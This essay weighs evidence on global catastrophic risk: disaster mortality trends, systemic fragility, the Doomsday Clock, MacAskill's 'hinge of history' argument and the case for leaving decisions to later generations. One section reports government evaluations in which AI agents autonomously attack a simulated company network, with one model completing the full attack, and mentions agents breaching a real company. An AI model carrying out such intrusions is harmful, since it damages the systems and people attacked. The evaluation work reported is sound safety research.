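Floods and storms happen often enough to show trends. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) covers 16,412 events from 1980 to 2016, including floods, windstorms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells, from a database kept by the insurer Munich Re. Formetta and Feyen drew circles with radii from 50 to 400 kilometres around the centre of each event, then used maps to estimate the population and economic output inside. For river and coastal floods, they counted only the flood plains. They divided deaths by the number of people exposed to get a mortality rate, and losses by the output exposed to get a loss rate.

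The number of recorded events grew by about 17 a year, and the damage grew by $2.6 billion a year. But between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the mortality rate fell by a factor of 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly five. Both fell fastest in poorer countries, although the mortality rate there was still 4.4 times as high as in richer ones at the end of the period. The improvement slowed over time.

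This is the strongest evidence against a general rise in fragility. More people and property were exposed to disasters, yet each exposed person was much less likely to die. Some of the fall may come from better record-keeping. If the database now includes many small floods that would have gone unrecorded in 1980, the typical recorded flood becomes milder even if people are no safer. But other work also found declines. *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* finds that the median fatality rate fell by 69.8 percent between 1990 and 2020, though in the least developed regions it was still three to five times as high as elsewhere. According to Our World in Data, the World Meteorological Organization found that deaths from weather and climate disasters fell almost threefold from 1970 to 2019.

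*The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* is less encouraging. In countries with high human development, the average flood or storm killed 86 people in the 1990s and 16 in 2013–2022. In the most developed countries, the average fell from 11 to 8. It did not change significantly in less developed countries, and the share of affected people who died did not change significantly anywhere. The report uses a different database, and it divides deaths by the number of people a disaster affected, not by everyone living nearby. Flood defences and evacuations could lower the death rate among everyone nearby without lowering it among the people the water reaches. That might explain some of the difference in results, but not the disagreement about poorer countries, where Formetta and Feyen found the fastest improvement.

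All these studies are better at describing ordinary disasters than extreme ones. Formetta and Feyen, for example, took the median mortality rate for each year. Cyclone Nargis, which left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in 2008, affects that median no more than a storm with a mortality rate just above it would.

The Munich Re data also contain no deaths from drought. This may partly explain why Formetta and Feyen count about 815,000 deaths from 1980 to 2016, while *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* gives 1.6 million for 1980 to 2022, using another database. Disaster databases also generally leave out indirect losses such as lost jobs and interrupted business, according to Climate Change Post (2019), a website that summarized Formetta and Feyen's study. Manheim expects one failure to cause another through these indirect losses, so Formetta and Feyen's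 study tests his idea only in part.

### Shocks that spread between systems

Manheim could also reply that a fragile world may cope very well with ordinary shocks. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) explains how. It covers catastrophes on the scale of a tenth of humanity dying, and argues that lists of hazards such as asteroids or pandemics leave out much of the danger, because the damage also depends on how vulnerable the world is and on amplification, when a shock causes far more harm than its direct impact. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the lost trade cost billions of dollars.

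They identify three trends that could make amplification worse. Countries are more closely connected. The number of air passengers rose from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and trade in food has grown substantially. Systems are also less diverse. Food production, for example, relies on a few grains, companies and countries. People also depend more on technology that no individual fully understands.

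The team illustrates the effect of connection with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall. If each untied ladder has a 1 percent chance of falling in a year, one falls every year on average. If the tied ladders have a 0.1 percent chance of falling in a year, the average loss drops to one ladder every ten years. Someone who watched the tied ladders for fifty years would have a 95 percent chance of seeing none fall, and could honestly report that ladders had become much safer. Yet the chance of losing all hundred at once, once negligible, would now be about 5 percent over those fifty years. Disaster statistics likewise look the same whether the world has become safer or has exchanged frequent small losses for a rare enormous one.

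Arnscheidt and colleagues assemble good evidence that the three trends are real and that shocks have spread in particular cases. Their paper presents a conceptual framework with no new data, and it does not measure whether the trends have made a global catastrophe more likely overall. They say only that there are signs of rising vulnerability and suggest that each trend adds to the risk. They also acknowledge that trade can relieve a local shortage and that modern farming has greatly raised yields. Their Suez example is evidence of resilience as well as fragility, because salvage crews freed the ship within a week and trade resumed.

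A hypothesis that predicts fewer small losses right up to the collapse is hard to test. Researchers might do better to compare how long supplies took to recover, in different decades, from medium-sized shocks that struck many countries at once, such as pandemics or simultaneous harvest failures. Such shocks have been rare, so the comparison would be weak, but it could at least count against the hypothesis.

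### What attackers can now do

Bostrom's argument about lone attackers depends on how much harm a small group can cause, and tests of AI models measure part of this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports how far successive models got when they attacked it without human help, each with the same computing budget. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-guarded company should be harder to attack, although AI agents did break into a real company's systems in July 2026.

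The best evidence in biology is a randomized trial with 153 novices, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the workflow, which was the main endpoint. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with no benefit and with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

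The trial used models from mid-2025, while the most striking network results came from models released in 2026. The tasks also differ. An AI model can carry out a network attack by itself, but a novice in a laboratory has to handle the cells and liquids, which takes skill that good instructions do not supply. The difference in results therefore doesn't mean that AI helps people attack computers but not make pathogens.

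Taking over one company's network is far less destructive than the mass killing that Bostrom fears. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so civilization becomes easier to damage only if attackers gain more from them than defenders do. Neither study measured how much the models help defenders.

### The Doomsday Clock

In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. A panel of experts sets the Clock by judgment. When it first appeared in 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she liked how it looked. The hands were also at seven minutes throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended before the panel could respond. Since 2007 the panel has also considered climate change, so earlier and later settings are not directly comparable.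 The Clock is now closer to midnight than it was in the mid-1980s, when the world had far more nuclear warheads. The panel may be right that the danger is greater now, but no formula converts the seconds to a probability, and nobody can check whether moving the hands from 89 seconds to 85 was correct.

Organizations that work on global risk have made similar judgments. In *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape of the Global Challenges Foundation write that global risks are accelerating and reinforcing one another. They credit the foundation's "bird's eye view" across many issues for this judgment. The foundation also supports groups that campaign for stronger global governance. Such statements show what well-informed people fear, but they should not be added as evidence to the wars and new technologies that prompted them, because that would count the same facts twice.

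### Which way the measures point

Conflicts between states, deaths in organized violence and the ability of AI models to attack computer networks have all increased in recent years. Death and loss rates from climate-related hazards have fallen for decades, although the improvement has slowed and some of the poorest countries may not have benefited. The record of wars cannot show whether the risk of a very large one has changed. Collecting enough data to tell could take more than a century, so anyone who has to decide sooner must rely on weaker evidence. No one has measured the net effect of growing interdependence, and there is almost no data on shocks large enough to threaten civilization. The available data support the claim that some shocks are becoming more common or easier to cause, but not the broader claim that societies absorb shocks less well than they used to.

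## Whether the present is an unusually influential time

Data on wars and disasters cannot show whether this generation faces a decisive moment, so some philosophers ask how likely it is that, of all the people who will ever live, those alive now have the most power over how things turn out. Parfit, who called the present the "hinge of history", went further in a 2015 talk in Oxford than he had in his books. He said it seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could start a civilization that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it." MacAskill quotes the talk but argues that the hinge claim, stated precisely, is quite unlikely to be true.

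### What MacAskill means by influence

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. This measures what people could do, whether or not they do it. He imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to discourage him from entering politics. That person would be highly influential even if they said nothing. Because the measure is per unit of resources, a century can be full of major events and still give one more person little opportunity to do good. Danger alone does not make a time influential, since people must also be able to reduce it.

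MacAskill chose this definition to help decide whether people who care about the long-run future should spend their resources now or invest them for later people to use. Since investments can grow for centuries, he thinks the default should be to wait unless today's opportunities are exceptional. Parfit's hinge claim covered the next few centuries, but if the decisive century is the one after next, it makes sense to save for it. MacAskill therefore tests a bolder claim, that people alive today are among the very most influential (the top million, say) of the astronomical number who will ever live.

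### The base-rate argument

The argument starts from the Self-Sampling Assumption, which Bostrom named. It says that before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if they had been randomly selected from everyone in the population. For example, a given person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest people. Similarly, if *n* people will ever live, a person's prior probability of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*.

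MacAskill then estimates *n*. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, so even a billion people per century would mean 10,000 trillion people to come. If humanity settled 0.1 percent of the stars in the Milky Way, each with as many people as the Earth, there would be a trillion trillion. The prior of being among the top million would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With his much more cautious figure of a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is one in 100 million, about the same as the chance of winning the lottery.

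Strong enough evidence can raise a low prior. The strength of evidence is measured by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and 100 counts as "decisive". It would take about fifteen such trials, all independent and in agreement, to reach 10 million. MacAskill wrote that the arguments for a time of perils, or for AI that locks in values, were informal. He said they were not based on data or well-understood mechanisms, nor generally on extrapolated trends, and that few outsiders had examined them closely.

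Much of the improbability, however, comes from counting individuals. About eight billion people are alive now, so even if this generation decided everything, only one in 8,000 of them could be among the million most influential people. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior that this generation is the decisive one is about one in 12,500. Raising that to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 1,400, which is demanding but far less than 10 million. The remaining factor of about 8,000 is the evidence needed to show that a particular person is unusually well placed, which is easy for a head of government or the director of an AI company to provide. The case for acting together soon requires only the claim about the generation.

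Ord has proposed starting instead from the Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical rule that would give early people a much better chance of being the decisive ones. MacAskill agrees that there are reasons to expect early people to matter more, but thinks these reasons should count as evidence and not be built into the prior. He also objects that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people had very likely already lived.

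### Why the conclusion looks "fishy"

People often rightly believe things that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about one in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet someone who sees the cards laid out should believe that they came in that order. If the cards came out perfectly sorted by suit and rank, however, they should conclude that nobody had shuffled the deck. MacAskill calls this kind of result "fishy", meaning that it is improbable on the usual assumptions but probable under another explanation that is itself not too unlikely. The belief that one lives at the hinge of history is fishy because poor reasoning could easily produce it.

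Suppose a generation has a prior probability of one in 12,500 of being the decisive one, and one generation in a hundred wrongly concludes that it is. Even if a decisive generation always recognized itself, a generation that reached this conclusion would have less than a 1 percent chance of being right.

MacAskill suspects two biases in particular lead people to see the present as unusually influential. One is that present events are vivid, while future technologies are unknown and people take past upheavals for granted. The other is that those who want more done about extinction risk, among whom he includes himself and Parfit, have a motive to overstate the present's influence.

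His example of the first bias is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to destroy the feudal lords at once. Li Si wrote, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." If the ruler waited, the lords would recover and form an alliance against Qin, and nobody could conquer them afterwards. Modern appeals about a closing window are very similar. But Qin did conquer its rivals, in 221 BC, so Li Si may have been right about the window. He could judge from what he knew of the lords whether they were about to unite, but he had no basis for comparing that moment with 10,000 ages. The example is a better warning against claims about all of history than against claims that a particular opportunity will soon disappear.

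### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's inductive argument doesn't depend on any prior. He argues that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so people in the future should be more influential than people today.

MacAskill compares the present with 1600. A well-educated European of that time believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He did not know about the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about it. He also thought slavery natural and approved of torturing heretics. Such a person would have done better to pass his money on to us than to spend it on his own plans for the distant future.

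MacAskill admits that the comparison is less clear for 1920 or 1970. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for example, had already identified possible dangers from AI. But the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change formed only between the 1970s and the 1990s, and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill sees equally large gaps today. Nobody knows how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous good. He warns that if people today are sufficiently mistaken about morality, even their best-intended efforts could do harm.

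He does not conclude that people should wait forever, since learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has less future left to influence.

Crowding can make a time less influential even while knowledge grows. Influentialness is the good done per unit of resources, and each additional person who works on a problem usually adds less. Someone who had helped found the study of AI safety in 1970 might have done more good per hour than someone who joins a large field today, despite knowing far less.

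### Reasons to think the present is special

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in ways that matter. If humanity has a long future in space, people today live very early, while civilization is still confined to one planet. In his talk, Parfit shared Sagan's worry that this leaves humanity exposed to asteroids. Being confined to one planet also keeps civilization small, so a given amount of resources is a larger share of the total, and one person can reach almost everyone else almost instantly. MacAskill says that these facts, especially the small size of civilization, should greatly raise one's estimate of how likely the hinge claim is to be true.

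He then gives reasons not to raise it too much. The chance of an asteroid collision is about one in a hundred million per year, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres wide. Nearly two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk comes from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and a second planet would offer little protection against that. People may also stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and even a civilization spread across the solar system could still communicate within hours. So living on one planet does not make this century unusual.

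He considers fast growth the strongest reason to think the present is influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year. If it grew by only 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, and the present belongs to a brief, exceptional phase. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, those inventions are more likely to appear when people are inventing quickly. Anyone who sees even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a phase of fast growth should see at least the same chance that it falls in the 10,000 years or so around the present. But the argument applies equally to any century in that phase. Rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which might make people who care about the distant future less influential.

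### The next thousand years

A critic of MacAskill's argument pointed out that nobody today can send resources to the distant future, so the influence of people living in a million years does not matter for present decisions. MacAskill largely accepts this and considers a narrower claim, that people today are among the most influential of those who will live in the next 1,000 years. He still thinks this is unlikely, because fast growth and humanity's confinement to a single planet distinguish the coming millennium from later ones but do little to distinguish this century from the next few.

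The restriction weakens MacAskill's base-rate argument more than he allows. If 100 billion people live during those 1,000 years, those alive now will be 8 percent of them. That is already close to one in ten, a probability that took a Bayes factor of 10 million to reach in the original argument. A single decade is 1 percent of the period, and raising a probability from 1 percent to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of only 11. Ordinary evidence about technology and politics can be that strong. Over this period, MacAskill's case therefore rests mainly on the inductive argument, together with his warnings about bias.

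### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim is different from Parfit's. For Parfit, the hinge of history is the time when survival is most uncertain and preventing extinction is most urgent. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and spread to the stars. If people knew it was true, they would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction, because they would know it was a very long way off.

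One remedy is to say that the future population is astronomical in expectation, meaning on average across the possibilities, so that near-term extinction remains possible. But then the prior is no longer so small. Mogensen shows that if *N* is the future population in millions, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives a prior of E(1/*N*), the expected value of 1/*N*, rather than 1/E(*N*), which can be much smaller. Suppose the future will contain either 1 million people or 999 million, with equal probability. If there are only a million people, each of them is certain to be among the top million, so the correct prior is just over one in two. The expected population is 500 million, so 1/E(*N*) would be one in 500.

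Mogensen applies this to the human future. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, an individual alive today has a prior of at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, of being among the million most influential people from now on. This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. The prior for the generation as a whole is at least 10 percent, because a last generation is automatically the most influential of those that remain.

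Mogensen's correction helps defend the view that the present is unusually influential because humanity may end soon, but it does much less for someone who expects humanity to survive and never face a comparable test again. MacAskill attributes to Parfit the conditional claim that if civilization survives the next few centuries, people today will turn out to have been among the most influential ever. Once survival is assumed, the total number of people who will ever live is enormous again, so the prior probability that people today are among the most influential is low again.

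MacAskill might instead compare people today only with those who have already lived. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential so far is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen answers that past people matter here only as evidence about future people, since nobody can send resources to the past. Besides, MacAskill himself believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them.

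That belief also creates a problem for the inductive argument, because by MacAskill's own rule the belief should start with a low prior. He mostly compares the present with earlier dates and says little to show that, for example, people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. It is also strange to say that later people have more influence, since earlier people can affect everything that comes after them. The claim makes sense only because the definition of influentialness leaves out investment. Anything past people achieved by shaping their successors' opportunities and goals may count as investment, and so be excluded from the comparison.

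Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of altruists as investment, but he mentions shaping a society's values, perhaps through religious institutions, as a possible opportunity for direct influence in 1600. A natural definition of investment, using resources for the sake of the distant future, would include all work against extinction on behalf of future generations. An AI treaty would also be hard to classify, because governments would spend political effort on it now partly so that later people still had choices to make.

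Even with a clear line, the trend MacAskill describes might not favour waiting. If the good people can do by spending directly had risen steadily, but the good they can do by investing had always equalled it, the trend would give no reason to prefer either today. To support waiting, MacAskill would need to show how the difference between the two has changed, and Mogensen notes that MacAskill does not appear to compare them.

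Mogensen concludes only that MacAskill has not made a convincing case against the hinge claim. He adds that the writers MacAskill criticizes are even less clear about what they mean by importance.

### How MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had moved much closer to the view he once criticized. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He was working on how to prepare for the very rapid technological change that might follow, and published a paper on this with Fin Moorhouse that year.

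MacAskill described his earlier argument as an "outside view", which means treating the present as a typical time and expecting broad trends to continue. An "inside view" means reasoning from the mechanisms behind events. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus infections seriously could see that the world was about to change dramatically. MacAskill had been informally comparing the two approaches' predictions, and he thought that certain people who took the inside view had been consistently right about the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, solar power and the progress of AI. Some had made far more than market returns by betting on their predictions.

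He also thought the evidence about AI had improved a lot. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. Investment was taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expected unusually fast progress towards human-level AI over the next five to ten years. He acknowledged that superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) did not share many of his views.

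Some of this answers his own earlier objections. He had complained that the case for a decisive moment lacked data, and there were now measured trends in AI. He had also said that the best arguments applied equally to any of the next few centuries, whereas the argument from investment applies to a particular decade. But it shows only that progress should be fast during that decade. If investment stops growing before AI reaches human level, progress may slow and the decisive period, if there is one, may come much later.

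The forecasting record bears on his charge of fishiness because it is evidence, though weak, about whether people who reason this way are reliable. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he wished he had made the comparison more formally, and he gave no count of failed predictions. His examples also concern trends that people could check within a few years, and being right about solar power does not show that someone can judge whether the 2030s will matter more than the 2230s.

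So the new evidence does not overcome his argument against the claim about all of history, because that would take a Bayes factor of 10 million and nothing he cited comes close. The evidence is much more relevant to the restricted claim about the next 1,000 years, where a far smaller factor is enough. It also bears on his inductive argument, which assumes that later people will still be able to use what they have learned. If AI could lock in the course of the future within decades, their better knowledge might come too late.

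### Very influential, but not the most

Someone who accepts MacAskill's earlier argument could still say that the present is enormously influential, and that it matters little whether another time is more so. MacAskill replies that it matters a lot, because if a future time will be even more influential, people who care about the long run should pass their resources on to that time.

This is a good reply about money, which a foundation can keep for a century. But governments cannot save their rivals' willingness to sign a treaty. If that willingness exists only now, the prospect of a more influential time in 2300 is no reason to forgo a treaty. Pursuing one now competes with saving for later only to the extent that it uses money and effort that someone could otherwise have saved.

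Even money saved for a later period may never reach it. Suppose each dollar could do ten times as much good then, but savings have only a 5 percent chance of lasting that long and being used as intended. Before counting any growth in the savings, saving the money would do half as much expected good as spending it now. The chance of reaching a more influential century is also worth protecting, and human extinction would end it.

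If wiser people will have more influence later, that strengthens the case for measures they can undo, such as a limit on AI that expires after ten years unless governments renew it.

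## Arguments for and against leaving hard decisions to later generations

A limit that expires after ten years leaves the next decision to people who will know how those ten years went. Some writers would go much further and leave the largest questions, such as what humanity should do with the rest of its future, to people born centuries from now. Critics reply that each generation has selfish reasons to postpone hard decisions, and that some choices will no longer be available by the time anyone is wise enough to make them. A newer proposal is to leave the hard questions to AI.

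### The case for deferral

Later generations will probably know more about both ethics and science. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), asks readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent two thousand years ago. Almost everyone now would regard that as a disaster. People today have no good reason to think their own moral views are the first that need no correction.

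Later generations may also be richer. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich, so a safeguard with a fixed price will take about a seventh as large a share of their income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that societies seem to invest more in safety as their incomes rise.

A different argument is that later people have a right to decide for themselves. *A dilemma on longtermist planning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares planning the distant future to colonizing it. In its example, the conquest of the Americas would still have been wrong if Columbus had told the people there that Europeans meant to subjugate them, given them a few rifles to copy, warned them about smallpox and allowed them 200 years to prepare.

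This argument would hold even if later people were no wiser than people today, or were likely to choose badly. It doesn't favour inaction, because a generation that lets a dangerous technology spread also makes a choice for its successors, who never agreed to live with it. The post does not recommend giving up long-term planning. Respect for later people's freedom is a reason to preserve their choices, which may take a good deal of work now.

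### Safety now, values later

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides the work between generations. The present one should bring humanity to existential security, when the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Humanity could then begin what he calls the long reflection, a period for working out which future would be best. He thinks starting the reflection now would do no harm, but safety is more urgent. "This is the task of our time," he writes. "The rest can wait." People might never reach certainty or full agreement about ethics, but they could at least work out how much of each would be enough to go ahead.

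Nobody has settled how long the reflection should last. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes proposals ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

Soares applies a similar division to AI. He would like a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AI that could destroy humanity, but he doesn't expect one. He expects that a small group will probably have to use powerful AI to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. He thinks the group should then do as little else as possible and return the question of how to shape the future to a process that allows for moral growth.

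Soares knows that this would give a few people an alarming amount of power. He is optimistic that they would give it back, partly because he thinks most people would rather leave room for moral progress than lock in their present opinions, and partly because he thinks those willing to save the world tend also to be willing to share control of it. He bases this optimism about their character largely on the alignment researchers he knows, but a company's directors or a government might make the decision instead. A group strong enough to stop every rival would also be strong enough to keep its power if it changed its mind, so his plan must include a way to compel the handover that is set up beforehand.

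### Whether safety can come first

Stocker objects in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity may be unable to reach safety without first making the decisions it meant to postpone. The danger of nuclear war comes mainly from politics, and eliminating it might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create such an order is the kind of question that Ord's plan leaves for later. *Long reflection*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the further objection that it makes little sense to treat reducing risk and choosing among moral options as separate stages, because reducing risk so often means giving up some of those options.

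How much this matters depends on how long the reflection is meant to last. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years, humanity would need to reduce existential risk to about 0.1 percent per century, roughly 160 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. That might well take a new world order. For a reflection of three centuries, the same chance of survival would require a risk of about 3.5 percent per century, about a fifth of his estimate. Arms control, better defences against disease and careful development of AI might conceivably achieve that without a world government. So the plan is much more plausible if the reflection is short, or if people can reflect and improve their safety at the same time.

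If humanity stopped building ambitious things for thousands of years, it might also become worse at the reasoning the pause was meant to protect. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* points out that engineering raises the status of logical thinking and trains people in skills that moral philosophers can use. This loss is speculative, but it exposes a tension in the case for deferral, since much of the growth in knowledge that makes later people better judges has come with the growth in technology that endangers them.

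The review of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the more basic objection that some ethical questions can't wait, because the answers affect which risks people should reduce and what counts as safety. Its example is the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living but not good to create people whose lives are worth living. Some defenders of this view conclude that a peaceful extinction would be better than a long future, because even a good future would contain many miserable lives that the happy ones could not offset. They would still regard a permanent dystopia as terrible, so avoiding dystopia has wider support than avoiding extinction.

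The difference affects what to do now. Suppose a system of global surveillance would make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely. Someone who thinks extinction is by far the worst outcome might accept it, but a defender of the asymmetry would refuse. They can't leave their disagreement to the long reflection, because by then the system would already exist.

Ord replies that even people who find the asymmetry convincing might be wrong, and extinction would rule out a future that might be wonderful. If humanity survives and later becomes confident that the asymmetry is true, it can still choose a peaceful end. The Notre Dame reviewer answers that survival can close off options too, because humanity might become trapped in a dreadful state, unable to escape even through extinction. So the appeal to keeping options open does not settle the matter, and the full calculation might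 favour survival only narrowly.

The reviewer also lists questions about evidence that matter now, such as how sceptical people should be about estimates for unprecedented events. Depending on the answer, the risk this century might be one in a thousand instead of one in six, which would change how much people should sacrifice for safety.

These objections do not refute Ord's plan, but they mean that fewer questions can wait. People can leave open how a galactic civilization should live, but they need at least a provisional view of how bad tyranny is compared with extinction before they approve any measure that trades one against the other. Some measures involve no such trade. Early detection of new diseases, for example, makes extinction less likely and gives a tyrant little extra power.

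### Passing the buck

A generation often benefits from postponing a decision. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, the philosopher Gardiner distinguishes front-loaded goods, which benefit the people who produce them and burden later generations, from back-loaded goods, which do the opposite. Cheap energy from coal is front-loaded, and work to prevent a distant catastrophe is back-loaded. If each generation cares only about what happens in its own time, it will produce too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones, a problem Gardiner calls intergenerational buck-passing.

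*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006), a paper about climate change, describes a simplified case in which generations do not overlap. Almost every generation would rather that every generation restrict pollution than that none do. But each generation, when its turn comes, does better for itself by polluting, whatever the others do.

Suppose that each generation gains one unit by polluting and causes the next generation to lose three. If all of them pollute, the first generation gains one unit, and every later one has a net loss of two. If none pollute, nobody gains or loses. Every generation except the first would be better off if all of them held back, but the first has nothing to gain from doing so. The second generation cannot avoid its loss by holding back, because the first has already done the damage, and the second would also give up the unit it gains by polluting.

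Two companies in a race can sign a contract, punish cheating or make restraint a condition of other business, but generations that never meet can't. People in 2150 can't offer today's governments anything in return for restraint, or impose sanctions on them. Real generations overlap, but Gardiner doesn't think this solves the basic problem.

Delay can also increase the burden. A government that postpones cutting emissions lets people build more power stations and factories that run on fossil fuels, which makes the eventual change more expensive. The extra warming may harm generations that earlier action would have spared. It may even endanger a later generation so badly that its members can protect themselves only by harming people further in the future, for instance by emitting still more.

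The argument that later people will be rich enough to cope favours waiting only if income grows faster than the cost of fixing the problem. Suppose a problem would cost 5 percent of a year's income to fix today, and the cost grows by 4 percent a year while income grows by 2 percent. After fifty years, fixing it would cost about 13 percent of a year's income, even though people would be much richer.

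Gardiner also warns of what he calls moral corruption, in which a problem's complexity gives people respectable reasons to do what suits them. They may negotiate weak agreements and then celebrate them as great achievements. People can use the claim that our descendants will know more in the same way. MacAskill suspected that people who worry about extinction have a motive to exaggerate how much depends on the present. Everyone else has a motive to understate it, because that makes it easier to leave the problem to later generations. These motives don't show who is right, but it helps to ask who benefits from the delay and who is harmed by it. People who argue for waiting are more believable if they are ready to bear the harm it causes than if they will profit in the meantime.

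Gardiner considers three explanations for people's neglect of the future: ruthlessness, a shallow idea of their own good, and institutions that don't reflect their concern for their descendants. He believes the last matters most. Markets and governments with elections every few years have no good way to act on that concern. He proposes a global constitutional convention to create institutions that could. But that would itself be a large decision that later generations would have to live with, so anyone who takes those generations' freedom seriously would want them to be able to amend the result.

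His model fits climate change better than it fits some of the dangers from AI. If a catastrophe could happen within ten or twenty years, most of the people deciding now would suffer from it themselves. Their main difficulty would be rivalry among states and companies, although a president who expects to leave office in two years can still pass the problem to a successor.

### When a technology is easiest to change

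The British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Later generations understood those problems well but had built their lives around the car.

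The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made" (quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026).

Writers on AI often cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to act early, but it is equally a warning that early rules may address the wrong problems. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless for new technologies, so he advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. This is close to the case for deferral, except that someone has to act now to keep later correction easy.

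Croy replies that flexibility costs money, and that without some ability to predict, nobody can tell how much of it to buy. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have worked out what it would cost to monitor it either. Simply keeping as many options open as possible does not help, because every decision closes some options and opens others. People need to keep the desirable options, and they must be able to predict something to identify them. Croy thinks they often can, at least to some degree. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much more accurately than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of the car.

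*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that Collingridge's dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. Civil aviation is harder to analyse, but a limited number of competent organizations run it and have built many layers of precaution into their equipment and routines. Risks from scientific research are sometimes very poorly understood, but governments can control them through funding, and small communities of researchers can agree to pause. In some of these research cases, according to the article, people may just have been lucky.

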